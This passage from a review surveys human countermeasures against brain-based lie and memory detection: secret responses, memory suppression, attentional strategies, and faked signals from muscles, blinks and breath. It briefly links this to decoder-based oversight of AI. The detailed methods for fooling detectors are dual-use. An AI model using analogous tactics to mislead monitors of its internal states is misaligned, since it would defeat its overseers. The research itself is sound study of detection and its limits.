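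Investigators have used this format outside the laboratory. Lee Min-hee and colleagues, writing in Korean, reported that South Korean police, prosecutors and military investigators had used P300 tests in actual cases for about ten years. They said most such tests use three kinds of stimuli, and that the Korean police and prosecutors show items faster than the usual one every three seconds. A faster pace might leave less time for secret responses. In 2004, Rosenfeld and colleagues knew of only one published study of accuracy in the field, a Japanese study from 1993 that found accuracy close to chance.

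### Passing without doing anything

The results from the third week of the birth-date experiment are the hardest to explain. The students had apparently stopped using the countermeasure, since their reaction times returned to the level of the first week and they confirmed it in interviews. Yet 5 of the 12 still passed, with recordings that looked like those of innocent people, showing a large P300 to the target and little or none to the birth date. In a pilot study, 7 of 13 people had shown the same pattern.

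One possible explanation is that people stop responding to a test they have taken before. To check this, the researchers gave the test three times to ten other people who never learned a countermeasure. It detected nine in the first week and nine in the third. But with groups this small, 7 of 12 and 9 of 10 are not reliably different (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.16). The size of the waves is better evidence. The P300 to the birth date was clearly smaller in the third week than in the first among the students who had learned the countermeasure, but it declined only slightly, and not significantly, among those who had not.

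It is also unclear what changed in these students. If the irrelevant dates had kept the meaning that the secret responses gave them, their P300 should have stayed high, but it fell a little. The lasting change was in the response to the birth date, which for some reason no longer stood out. Rosenfeld and colleagues speculated that more intensive practice would let more people pass. If so, a person could train in advance and behave normally during the test, leaving the examiner no countermeasure to detect. A guilty suspect could rehearse at home with the true detail, but would have to guess the false details the test would use.

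### Two stimuli in each trial

In *The Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)*, Rosenfeld, Labkovsky and colleagues (2008) tried to fix the test. They thought that in the old format, any recognition of the probe had to compete for attention with deciding whether the word was the target. Competing tasks are known to shrink the P300, so if people could make the target decision later, the P300 to the probe should be larger, perhaps larger than the P300s to the irrelevant items even when a person had inflated those.

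In the complex trial protocol, each trial has two parts. First, a probe or an irrelevant word appears in white for 0.3 seconds, and the person presses the same button in either case to acknowledge seeing it. The screen then goes dark for 1.1 to 1.55 seconds. The word returns in colour, and the person presses one button if it is green (the target colour) and another if it is not. Only the brain's response to the white word counts towards the verdict. Every 20 to 30 trials, the researchers stop the test without warning and ask which word has just appeared, so that people cannot blur their vision and ignore the words.

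To give the countermeasure every chance to work, the researchers recruited 12 students from an advanced course in the subject. The students knew how the method was supposed to defeat the test, and they learned several days ahead which irrelevant words they would see and which secret response went with each. The probes were the students' family names, their mothers' first names and their home towns, with a different one each week. The test detected 11 of the 12 before they learned the countermeasure, 10 while they used it, and 11 afterwards. Rosenfeld's later review gives 10 of 11 for the middle week, but the original paper has 10 of 12, or 11 of 12 if the measurement window is adjusted for one man with unusual brain waves. In a near repeat, 12 people from the Chicago area learned the countermeasure just before the test, which detected all 12 with or without it. One of 12 innocent people failed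 the test.

The good third-week result does not show that the new format prevents the lasting effect seen in 2004. The students in the birth-date experiment hid the same date every time, whereas these students hid something new each week.

The P300 to the irrelevant words grew during the countermeasure week, as intended, but this time the P300 to the probe grew as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that people who want to respond secretly to every irrelevant word must first check whether a word is irrelevant, so they pay more attention to the probe. Meixner and Rosenfeld (2010), in *Countermeasure Mechanisms in a P300-Based Concealed Information Test*, found a further reason, which is that an item can stand out because it is the only one that requires no response. The probe's P300 was larger when people responded to every item except the probe than when they responded to all the items.

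This finding complicates the comparison with 2004. The students in the birth-date experiment had left one irrelevant date without a secret response, whereas in 2008 the probe was the only item without one. The new test may have done better partly because the countermeasure was weaker. The researchers acknowledged another flaw in the 2008 experiment. About half of the probes came back in the target colour, but only about one irrelevant in nine did. A guilty person might have noticed this and watched the probe more closely for a reason unrelated to the secret. The innocent group rarely failed, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, but innocent people had no reason to single out the probe.

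Later experiments dealt with both problems. In *The P300-Based, Complex Trial Protocol for Concealed Information Detection* (Labkovsky and Rosenfeld, 2011), the second stimulus was a string of digits instead of a coloured copy of the first. Different groups of students secretly responded to between one and five items by silently thinking of a name. The group that did this for all five items was also responding to the probe, which was each person's birth date.

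| Items with a secret response | Detected by P300 | Flagged by slow reactions | P900 in the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 13 | 1 of 12 | No |
| 1 irrelevant | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | No |
| 2 irrelevants | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | Yes |
| 3 irrelevants | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | Yes |
| 4 irrelevants | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | No |
| 4 irrelevants and the probe | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | No |

The test still detected everyone in the group that used three secret responses, as the students in 2004 had. It wrongly flagged one of 13 innocent students. The new format itself therefore seems to help.

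The test also worked with details of a mock crime. According to Rosenfeld, students in a 2011 experiment by Winograd and Rosenfeld stole from a drawer without being told what they would find in it, so they could not rehearse the answer. The test detected 10 of 12 guilty students without countermeasures and all 12 with them. In a mock burglary experiment published in 2021, it detected 14 of 15 students who counted backward throughout, compared with 15 of 16 guilty students who did not count. Constant counting was an easier countermeasure to withstand because, like relaxation in a polygraph test, it affects every item alike.

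### Reaction times and the P900

The button press for the first word can also help reveal countermeasures. A person who wants to respond secretly has to recall which response goes with the word, and this delays the press. In 2008, each of the 24 people was significantly slower in the countermeasure week than in the first week. But the researchers had an honest recording of each person, and an investigator would have to obtain one. When the researchers compared people with the group instead, three of the 12 students who used countermeasures fell within the normal range.

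Labkovsky and Rosenfeld tested a rule that needs no earlier recording of the same person. They used the average reaction time of their innocent students, 479 milliseconds, to set a cut-off of 662 milliseconds, and flagged anyone slower. This identified 41 of the 60 countermeasure users and wrongly flagged two of the 23 people who used none. Since the cut-off came from innocent students in the same experiment, it might be less accurate with new people. Slow reactions also don't show what a person knows, because a nervous innocent person could invent a secret response for every word and be just as slow.

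The same experiment examined another possible sign, a positive brain wave about 900 milliseconds after the first word, which the researchers called the P900. It appeared over the front and top of the head, while the P300 is usually largest further back. It followed the probe, and only in the groups that responded secretly to two or three of the four irrelevants. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld suspected that it arises when a person realises that the word needs no secret response. They analysed the P900 only in group averages, so they did not show that it can identify an individual. Someone who responds secretly to just one irrelevant, or to all four, would apparently not produce it.

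People can also avoid the delay by making the secret response and pressing the button at the same time. In *A novel countermeasure against the reaction time index of countermeasure use* (2011), people who did this were as fast as people using no countermeasure, so their reaction times did not expose them. The P300 test still identified 11 of these 13 people, compared with 10 of the 12 who made the secret response first and 11 of the 12 who used no countermeasure. Hu and colleagues then increased the number of irrelevant items from four to eight. According to Labkovsky and Rosenfeld, this made even simultaneous responders measurably slower again, presumably because they had more items to track.

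### When the examiner does not know the true detail

In the tests described so far, the examiner knew which item was the probe, but an investigator trying to prevent a crime may not. Suppose the police suspect that someone is planning an attack in one of several cities. They can show the suspect all the names and check whether the largest P300 clearly exceeds the others. Meixner and Rosenfeld simulated this in 2011. Students planned a mock attack and wrote a letter justifying their choices, and the researchers then tested them on the date, method and city. Rosenfeld reported that the test separated all 12 planners from 12 innocent students when the probe was known. When the probe was unknown, the test still detected 10 of the planners, with no false positives.

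Those students used no countermeasures. Lukács and colleagues saw that this version would be much easier to beat. A guilty person has to raise the average P300 of all the irrelevants when the examiner knows the probe, but when the examiner doesn't, a single irrelevant with a larger P300 than the true detail is enough to make the examiner pick the wrong item. Hu and colleagues had already found a hint of this in their experiment. When people used secret responses for only two of eight irrelevants, those two produced larger P300s than the other six, but the effect disappeared when they did so for four or six.

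Lukács and colleagues tested 60 people in Hungary, all from outside Rosenfeld's laboratory, using each guilty person's family name as the probe and six other family names as irrelevants. One group used the established method on two of the irrelevants, thinking of their father's name for one and their mother's for the other. Another group used a simpler method the researchers designed, silently saying one word, such as "dog", when either of the two chosen names appeared and another, such as "cat", for everything else, including their own name. Their own name therefore got the same response as the other four irrelevants, and the two chosen names became the exceptions.

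| Group | Detected, compared with the average irrelevant | Detected, compared with the largest irrelevant | An irrelevant beat the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, no countermeasure | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Guilty, parents' names | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Guilty, two words | 12 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

As the last column shows, an examiner who did not know the probe would have settled on a false detail for 13 of the 31 countermeasure users. This could be worse than an ordinary miss, because the examiner might identify the wrong city as the target of the attack, based on apparently strong evidence.

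Rosenfeld replied in the 2019 review that the new countermeasure is difficult and requires much practice, and said the laboratory was testing this. The Hungarian experiment does not support this view. Participants usually practised for 80 to 100 trials, and the whole session, including fitting the electrodes and the test itself, lasted about an hour. They also misled the examiner about equally often by thinking of their parents' names, so success did not depend on the new method.

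The ordinary version of the test, with a known probe, worked in its first independent trial, but not as well as Rosenfeld's review suggests. The review put the detection rate above 90% even with countermeasures. In the trial, the rate at the usual cut-off was 88% for people who thought of their parents' names and 80% for those who used the two words. The area under the curve was 0.93 and 0.94 for these groups, and 0.98 for guilty people who used no countermeasure. These differences could easily be due to chance.

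The comparison with the largest irrelevant also matters when the examiner knows which item is the probe. The 2008 paper introduced it as a stricter rule, because a probe can exceed the average irrelevant even when one irrelevant exceeds the probe. Under this rule, the test detected only 8 of the 12 advanced students during their countermeasure week, compared with 11 of 12 in the other two weeks. An examiner who adopts the rule to protect innocent people therefore makes countermeasures more effective. Lukács and colleagues recommended against using the rule to clear anyone, but thought it could still strengthen a finding of guilt.

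A person's own name is also unusually easy to detect. In *P300-BASED MEMORY DETECTION APPLIED TO A MOCK TERRORISM SCENARIO*, Funicelli, Salphati and colleagues (2024) tested 41 students, using pictures of an accomplice, a crime scene and a mock bomb as probes. Accuracy, measured as area under the curve, ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 depending on the picture. Combining all three pictures gave 0.79 for guilty students who used no countermeasure. Another group used a different kind of countermeasure, trying to suppress their memories. If a probe is weak, there may be little difference between responses to it and to irrelevant items for a countermeasure to remove.

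All these experiments had low stakes. The Hungarian volunteers were competing for a canteen voucher worth about €1.60. Rosenfeld reported that attempts to raise people's motivation in the laboratory had not changed their P300s, and thought stronger motives in real cases were unlikely to change them either, but nobody had tested this. Motivation might still matter by making people practise the countermeasure for longer than an hour.

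### The same countermeasure in a scanner

Researchers have also used fMRI to detect concealed knowledge, with results that *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019) describes as mixed. By 2010, companies were selling lie detection based on brain scans, although no published fMRI study had tested countermeasures directly.

In *Lying in the Scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) adapted the secret responses of the P300 experiments to fMRI, training people to make small, hidden movements when certain irrelevant items appeared. Without the movements, activity in two regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, identified every person who was concealing something. When people made the movements, accuracy fell to 33%, and the group-level difference between deceptive and honest responses, which had been robust, disappeared.

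The movements could have had this effect without spoiling the images, because linking a finger press to a particular item makes that item important and changes the brain's response to it. The P300 experiments offer some support for this explanation. Lukács and colleagues noticed in published recordings that the P300 to an irrelevant item with a secret response peaked at the same time as the P300 to the probe. They concluded that it was a reaction to recognising the item as one that needed a response, not to the silent word that came afterwards. Separating recognition from response would be very hard in a scanner, because the BOLD signal is so slow that recognising the item, remembering what to do and moving the finger would merge into a single rise.

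## Suppressing recognition and directing thought elsewhere

The countermeasures described so far work mainly by enlarging the responses to neutral items. Shrinking the revealing response is harder because it means overriding recognition. Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, tested how automatic that recognition is. They had ten people play a burglar on a computer and then read the names of the objects they had found, mixed with new names. The participants told the old names from the new 98% of the time and said the memories came to mind almost entirely by themselves.

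Even so, people can try to stop such a memory from arriving, which psychologists call retrieval suppression.

### The think/no-think experiment

Most research on retrieval suppression uses a task that Anderson and Green introduced in 2001. *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed* (Satish, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. People first learn pairs of loosely related words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then see the first words of some pairs many times. If the word is green, they recall its partner and hold it in mind. If it is red, they keep looking at the word but try to stop the partner from entering their thoughts. In many versions, they report after each trial whether the partner came to mind anyway. Finally, they take a surprise memory test on all the pairs, including baseline pairs that they have neither recalled nor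 suppressed since learning them.

The unwanted words usually come to mind less often as people repeat the task. On the final test, people tend to remember the suppressed words worse than the baseline words. Lack of practice cannot explain this difference, because people didn't practice the baseline words either.

In EEG recordings, red words produce a smaller positive wave over the back of the head than green words, mostly between 500 and 800 milliseconds. Researchers take this wave as a sign of conscious recollection. It looks much like the P300 and appears at about the same time and place, so a recording from a memory test may contain both. Unlike the P300, the recollection wave may not depend on how rare an item is.

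Satish and colleagues used the task with memories that people have reason to avoid. Thirty-four students described ten occasions when they had done something wrong and ten when they had done something right, and gave each memory a title. The next day they saw the titles in green or red. The EEG again differed between recalled and suppressed memories, and the students got better at suppression with practice, though wrongdoing seemed harder to suppress than good deeds. People can therefore suppress personal memories as well as memorized word lists. However, the experiment compared suppression with deliberate recall and had no baseline memories, so it was not a detection test.

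### Two experiments in which suppression worked

Bergström and colleagues put the same instruction into a concealed information test. Their participants imagined breaking into houses, searched rooms on a screen and found 24 objects, such as a gold watch. They looked at each object for many seconds while they judged its value and decided whether to steal it. Each person then took three versions of a P300 test, in varying order and with different words:

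- In the innocent version, none of the words named an object from the burglary.
- In the cooperative version, some words did, and people tried to remember as much as they could about each object.
- In the uncooperative version, people tried to stop any memory of the burglary from coming to mind, without distracting themselves.

They had to read every word attentively in all three versions, and pressed the same buttons in each.

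The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 24 people each time. In Magdeburg, probes, irrelevants and targets were equally common. The P300 to the probes was smaller when people suppressed than when they cooperated (d = 0.50), and no different from that in the innocent version. In Cambridge, only one word in six was a probe, as in a normal test. The reduction was about the same size (d = 0.52), but this time the probes still produced a larger P300 than the irrelevants. In both cities the responses to targets and irrelevants stayed the same, so people had not simply stopped paying attention.

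In Cambridge, suppression lowered the area under the curve from 0.84 to 0.69 with one common way of measuring the P300. In Magdeburg, the test worked poorly even with cooperative people (0.60), probably because frequent probes produce small waves. The analysis found no other brain response that revealed who was suppressing, although the suppressors said it took a lot of effort.

The memories remained, and in a later recall test people remembered the suppressed objects at least as well as objects that had never come up in the EEG test. Bergström and colleagues concluded that the brain response shows whether someone is remembering at that moment rather than whether the memory exists.

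Hu, Bergström and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing Unwanted Autobiographical Memories Reduces Their Automatic Influences*, used the complex trial protocol, the version of the P300 test designed to resist countermeasures. Two groups of 26 students stole a ring from a professor's mailbox. The instructions never mentioned a ring, so the students learned what they were stealing only by taking it. One group then took the test normally, and the other was told to suppress the memory. A third group of 26 wrote their initials on a poster and knew nothing of a theft. Everyone expected $10 if the test found them innocent.

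Among thieves who took the test normally, the P300 to the word "ring" was 1.76 microvolts larger than the average P300 to six other items. Among suppressors, the difference was only 0.38 microvolts, which was not reliably above zero or reliably different from the innocent group's. The gap between the two groups of thieves was large (d = 0.79).

The experiment also included a reaction-time test that measures how readily people associate statements such as "I took a ring" with the truth. The suppressors' scores indicated guilt less strongly than those of the other participants who had committed the same theft.

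### Rosenfeld's replies

Rosenfeld was an author of the 2015 experiment, but he argued in the 2019 review that neither experiment showed a real weakness in the complex trial protocol.

Rosenfeld objected that the conditions in the 2013 work differed in how much people rehearsed. Rosenfeld wrote of comparison groups, and although the same people actually took all three versions of the test, the objection still applies. In the cooperative version, people saw each probe 12 times and spent two seconds each time recalling details, which could have enlarged the P300 beyond what an ordinary guilty person would produce. The reported reductions of 0.50 and 0.52 may therefore reflect both a real effect of suppression and an artificially large P300 in the cooperative version. Bergström and colleagues had recognized part of this problem, warning that helpful volunteers may recall a crime on purpose and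 make such tests look better than they are.

Comparing the suppressors with the innocent version avoids this problem, but the result is less impressive. The suppressors looked innocent only in Magdeburg, where the test hardly worked. In Cambridge, where it did work, they still showed a clear response to the probe. Neither experiment had a version in which guilty people received no instruction about their memories.

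The 2015 experiment had such a group, so the rehearsal objection does not apply to it. Rosenfeld pointed instead to the targets in the second half of each trial, which appeared in 50% of trials rather than the usual 20%. He said later work with Ward showed that this ratio makes the task more demanding, which probably shrinks the P300.

The ratio does not explain much by itself, because the thieves who took the test normally had the same ratio and their P300s still clearly identified them. It could matter only if it hurt suppressors in particular, perhaps because they were already short of attention.

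The way the researchers measured the wave is a more serious problem. The base-to-peak method measures the height of the P300 above the level just before the word appeared. The peak-to-peak method measures from the top of the P300 down to the bottom of the dip that follows it. Rosenfeld prefers the second method and reported that it is 25% to 35% more accurate, a finding that other laboratories have repeated. Hu and colleagues published both measures, and the result depends on which one an examiner uses:

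| Group | Probe minus irrelevants, base-to-peak | Probe minus irrelevants, peak-to-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, normal test | 1.76 µV | 2.60 µV |
| Guilty, suppressing | 0.38 µV | 1.97 µV |
| Innocent | −0.09 µV | 0.24 µV |

Suppression removed almost four fifths of the difference by the first measure but only about a quarter by the second. The suppressors had a smaller peak after the word "ring", but the dip that followed was much deeper than for the other words. *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, a later account of the same experiment, confirms that combining the peak and the dip detected individual suppressors accurately.

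Researchers disagree about what the dip means. Hu and colleagues suggested that it may reflect a conflict between automatic recognition and the effort to suppress it. Rosenfeld has argued that the dip is largely a by-product of the filters in EEG equipment, which make the P300 overshoot as it returns to its starting level. On this account, the dip carries information about the shape of the P300. Examiners can use the dip whichever explanation is right, because people who had nothing to recognise did not show the same difference.

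The Cambridge data fit this pattern. Suppression lowered the area under the curve for the peak-to-peak measure only from 0.83 to 0.76, a drop that could be due to chance. But the measure is not always better. In Magdeburg, it failed to detect guilty people whether or not they suppressed their memories.

### Later attempts to suppress the P300

Newer experiments have mostly failed to find suppression. In Rosenfeld, Ward and colleagues (2017), *Instructions to Suppress Semantic Memory Enhances or has no effect on P300*, the probes were names that people already knew. In the first experiment, 22 people took the test with and without instructions to suppress. When they tried to suppress, their P300s to the probes were larger and they reacted more slowly to all the items. In the second experiment, which used separate groups, the instructions made no difference.

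The first of these experiments used the same 50% target ratio that Rosenfeld had criticised in the 2015 study. If that ratio had made suppression look successful in 2015, it should have done the same here. The kind of memory may matter more, because people have heard their own names all their lives, whereas the students in 2015 had stolen the ring shortly before the test and seen it only once.

That cannot be the whole explanation, though. Rosenfeld also cited experiments with Ward in which suppressing memories of particular events either had no effect on the P300 to them or increased it. In a different laboratory, Funicelli and colleagues, whose mock bombing the previous section described, found that guilty students who tried to suppress their memories of it had slightly larger P300s than guilty students who did not. With all the pictures combined, the area under the curve was 0.90 for the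 suppressors and 0.79 for the others. The groups were small, so this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that suppression helped.

Suppression could plausibly have the opposite effect, because an instruction to keep one item out of mind gives that item a special meaning, much as a secret response gives meaning to an irrelevant item.

People can probably reduce the part of the response that comes from recollecting an event, at least when the memory is recent and the reminders are common. The evidence is hard to dismiss because the 2015 experiment assigned people to groups at random and included guilty people who took the test normally. But suppressing recollection is a poor way to beat a well-designed test, because the effect is much smaller when the examiner measures peak to peak, and several later experiments did not find it.

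Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, similarly concluded that countermeasures have a modest effect on well-constructed versions of the protocol. They added that perhaps only highly trained people could use them. The published successes don't support that suggestion, since Bergström's participants received little more than an instruction. Nobody knows what long training would achieve. Satish's students became better at suppression within a single session, but none of these experiments gave people weeks to practise.

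### Looking at the font, remembering a birthday

Bergström and Hu both told people not to distract themselves. Other researchers did the reverse and gave people something specific to think about.

They started from an fMRI experiment that Rissman and colleagues published in 2010. People studied 200 faces, and about an hour later saw them again in a scanner, mixed with 200 new ones. A pattern classifier, a decoder that sorts brain activity into categories, learned to tell faces people correctly recognised from faces they correctly judged to be new. It was right 83% of the time on average.

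In 2015, Uncapher, Rissman and colleagues asked people to mislead such a classifier. According to *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019), people disguised a face they had seen before by ignoring the feeling of recognition and studying the photograph's lighting and exposure. They disguised a new face by thinking of someone they knew who looked similar and reliving memories of that acquaintance. They also pressed the wrong button each time. The classifier's accuracy dropped to chance.

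Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, who wrote the 2019 paper, adapted this method to a concealed information test. Twenty people lay in a scanner and watched the digits from 3 to 8 appear one at a time. One digit was a target, one was the probe and the other four were irrelevants. At first the probe meant nothing to them. Next they learned that it was their secret number, and tried to hide it from an experimenter who they believed was analysing their brain images in another room. In the last part they also used two mental strategies:

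- When they saw the secret number, they concentrated on its font, colour and size, to make it less meaningful.
- When they saw an irrelevant number, they thought of memories connected with it, to make it more meaningful.

They needed both, because either strategy alone would have left the secret number as the odd one out.

The researchers looked at seven brain regions that had responded to concealed information in their earlier experiment with finger and toe movements. These regions distinguished people who had a secret number from people who did not, with an average area under the curve of 0.86. The strategies reduced this to 0.71.

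Most of the change came from the response to the secret number, which fell by about a third in the seven regions. The response to the irrelevants rose only slightly, and not significantly. This is some of the best evidence that people can weaken a revealing response by thinking differently about the item. People did it in the scanner after only 12 practice trials. Their answers were not significantly slower, and a purely mental strategy involves no hidden movements that might show up in the motor cortex.

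### Why whole-brain patterns held up better

Hsu and colleagues also trained classifiers on three kinds of data: the average activity of each of the seven regions, all the voxels in those regions, and voxels from the whole brain. They trained some classifiers only on people who were not using strategies, and others on people who were.

| Data | Area, no strategies | Area, strategies new to the classifier | Area, classifier trained on strategies | Secrets detected at 20% false alarms, without and with new strategies |
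|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of seven regions | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 80%, 61% |
| Voxels in seven regions | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 75%, 37% |
| Whole brain | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 65%, 42% |

The whole-brain classifier was slightly less accurate at first, but its accuracy fell less when people used the strategies. This is probably because the seven regions respond to meaningful items, and the strategies change how meaningful the items are. A whole-brain classifier can also use differences elsewhere. For example, while people used the strategies, a region low in the front of the brain, outside the seven, responded more strongly to the irrelevant numbers than to the secret one. A classifier trained on examples of the strategies could use a pattern like this to detect a secret.

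This advantage is less secure when the strategies are new to the classifier. The drop from 0.79 to 0.73 was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 20 people can easily miss a real drop of that size. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%, the whole-brain classifier's detection rate fell from 65% of the secrets to 42%. The same weakness could affect the neural rewards proposed for AI if developers train their decoders only on cooperative volunteers, as Zhang and colleagues did.

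### Resisting a language decoder

People can use similar methods against a decoder that reconstructs language, although it doesn't test whether they recognize a probe. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues recorded three people with fMRI while each listened to about 16 hours of stories. For each person, they trained a model to predict the brain activity a passage would produce. To decode new activity, they used a language model to suggest continuations word by word and kept those whose predicted activity best matched the recording. The decoded text often captured the meaning of a story but seldom its exact words.

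The researchers then asked the same people to resist decoding while a story played by silently counting by sevens, naming and imagining animals, or telling themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story disrupted the decoding most clearly. Counting probably interfered less because the decoder relies on meaning, and numbers carry little of it. People can also resist by not cooperating with the training, since decoders trained on other people's recordings performed barely above chance.

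Brain implants make it harder to withhold speech. Some people who cannot speak have electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and a computer turns their attempts to talk into text. Kunz and colleagues studied four such people in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025). Imagined speech produced patterns similar to attempted speech, but weaker, and a decoder could recognise imagined sentences. It could also pick up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as number words while a person counted shapes on a screen.

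The researchers built safeguards into the decoders instead of relying on users to keep their thoughts quiet. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence and respond only to attempted speech. Another stayed locked until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Both methods protect the user only if the people who build and run the device want them to. A user facing an uncooperative operator would have to resort to thinking about animals, and the experiment did not test how well that works against an implant.

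### An older measure of preference

Clinicians have faced the same problem for decades with penile plethysmography, which measures a man's erection while he watches or listens to sexual material to assess his sexual preferences. Although the response feels involuntary, Laws and Rubin showed in 1969 that men could reduce it by at least half when instructed to, while still watching a film that normally aroused them. Only a handful of men took part, so the experiment shows that inhibition is possible but not how common it is. One remedy is a task that requires attention to the material. Quinsey and Chaplin reported in 1988 that men found it much harder to disguise their responses when they had to press buttons to mark certain kinds of content in the recordings they heard. Such a task prevents people from ignoring the material, but it may not stop retrieval suppression, since Bergström's participants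 read every word and still avoided recalling some of the memories.

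## False signals from muscles, eyes and breathing

A person who cannot weaken a brain response may still be able to mask or imitate it by clenching their jaw, blinking or holding their breath. Producing a false signal this way takes little skill, but it is harder to change the result in the intended direction.

### Muscles in the EEG

Muscle fibres contract when short electrical pulses travel along them. Many fibres fire out of step, so together they produce a fast, irregular voltage. The brain's rhythms get much weaker as frequency rises, and the skull weakens them further. The muscles of the face, jaw and neck lie outside the skull, some directly under the electrodes, so above about 20 hertz (Hz, cycles a second) their signals often mask the brain's.

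*High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* reports that muscle activity is typically strongest at 30–40 Hz in the muscle that wrinkles the brow, 50–60 Hz in a chewing muscle, and around 100 Hz in the neck muscles. The brow and jaw signals start at about 15 Hz. These ranges overlap with the beta and gamma rhythms, so muscle activity from a frown can be mistaken for brain activity from hard thinking.

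*Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers in Australia measured how much of an ordinary EEG comes from muscles. They recorded six healthy volunteers resting with their eyes closed, then gave them a drug that paralysed them for about an hour and recorded them at rest again while a ventilator breathed for them. Over much of the scalp, power at 50–100 Hz was 5 to 200 times as high before paralysis as during it. In the beta band (13–30 Hz), it was about twice as high. Muscle contamination was lowest at the centre of the scalp and at frequencies below 20 Hz. The group had already concluded in 2007, from its first two volunteers, that most of the scalp signal above 20 Hz comes from muscles.

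The study tested only six people, but the effect was very large. It may be larger in people sitting upright, because these volunteers rested their heads on a chair and needed their neck muscles less.

Asking people to relax does not solve the problem, because some head muscles stay active at rest, as *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* reports. Mental effort can also increase muscle activity, which is recorded by electromyography (EMG). *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) reached this conclusion using recordings from 98 people doing mental tasks and from four others under paralysis. A person may therefore raise a "brain" signal by unknowingly tensing muscles.

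In an invented example, the brain contributes 1 unit of gamma power at an electrode and the muscles contribute 20, for a total of 21. If the person tenses slightly and muscle power rises by a tenth, to 22, the total becomes 23. The brain's own gamma power would have to triple to raise the total as much.

### Blinks and closed eyes

The front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back. When the eyes turn, the positive side moves towards some electrodes and away from others. In a blink, the eyelid slides over the front of the eye and carries some of its voltage to the forehead. The current spreads through the head, so electrodes far from the eyes also record it, though less strongly. A blink can produce more than 100 microvolts at the forehead, many times the size of a typical P300.

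Blinking is more useful against a P300 test than clenching the jaw. Muscle activity swings rapidly between positive and negative, so much of it cancels out when researchers average many trials. A blink is slow and always has the same sign, so it doesn't cancel out in this way. A thief who blinks about half a second after each irrelevant item adds a positive bump to the average for those items, roughly when a P300 would appear. An attentive examiner could recognise the bump as a blink, because blinks are largest at the front of the head and the P300 is largest further back.

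Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm. While the eyes are open, groups of neurons in the visual cortex respond to different parts of the scene, so their activity is out of sync. Without that input, many of them settle into a shared rhythm, and their voltages add up at the scalp because they rise and fall together. *Single channel approach for filtering electroencephalographic signals strongly contaminated with facial electromyography* shows the increase at the back of the head in the raw recording.

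This alpha activity comes from the brain, so software that removes artefacts (signals from other sources) should not remove it. But it could be misread as a sign of calm or boredom when the person has only shut their eyes. A camera is enough to show whether their eyes are closed.

### Breath, blood and scalp

When someone holds their breath, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and widens the brain's blood vessels. More fresh blood flows in while the neurons use about as much oxygen as before, so the BOLD signal rises much as it does after neural activity. Lack of oxygen contributes almost nothing to this change. According to *Non-invasive perfusion MR imaging of the human brain via breath-holding*, holding the breath for 16 seconds lowers arterial oxygen saturation by only about 0.65%. Faster or deeper breathing removes carbon dioxide and lowers the signal.

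De Riedmatten, Spencer and colleagues had 15 people hold their breath for 14 seconds at a time and confirmed that the BOLD signal depends strongly on breathing (*Evaluating the dependence of ADC-fMRI on haemodynamics in breath-hold and resting-state conditions*, 2025). Earlier studies they cited found a weaker link during normal breathing at rest. The delay between a breath and the resulting change in the signal varies by several seconds across the brain. The strongest effects fall largely within the default mode network, so they can look like coordinated brain activity.

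These effects are too slow to be convenient in a memory test that shows an item every few seconds, because the response to one held breath would continue into the next items. They suit neurofeedback better, where people often try to raise or lower a signal for 20 or 30 seconds at a time.

Breathing affects fNIRS in the same way, and the scalp adds a second problem. The light passes through the skin when entering and leaving the head, so the detectors also register blood in the skin. Excitement, a change in blood pressure or a wrinkled forehead can alter that blood flow. Researchers can subtract the signal from an extra detector placed within about a centimetre of the lamp, where most of the arriving light has travelled only through the scalp and skull. This subtraction does not remove the effect of carbon dioxide on the brain's vessels.

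### "Expensive breathing training"

Breathing ruined the original plan of one neurofeedback study. In *Just a very expensive breathing training?*, Weiss, Zamoscik and colleagues (2020) asked 38 healthy people to strengthen the connectivity between frontal brain regions and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Connectivity here is how closely the signals from two regions rise and fall together. Some participants saw their own connectivity on a thermometer-shaped display, and the others saw a recording of somebody else's.

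In the first training run, the group with real feedback had higher connectivity (one-sided p = 0.04). But people who breathed more slowly, or with less regular pauses, also had higher connectivity. Correcting the data with measurements from a breathing belt and a pulse sensor barely helped, since the correlation between connectivity and irregular pauses was still 0.61. Subtracting the average signal of the brain's grey matter, a method called global signal regression, brought the correlation close to zero. The difference between the groups was then no longer significant (p = 0.14).

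From rest to the first training run, breathing pauses also became more irregular in the real-feedback group than in the other group (p = 0.045). This fits the idea that the display taught people to breathe differently, but it was one of many exploratory comparisons. The correction doesn't prove that the original difference came from breathing either, because the average signal also contains neural activity. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that breathing and the target network might be genuinely linked.

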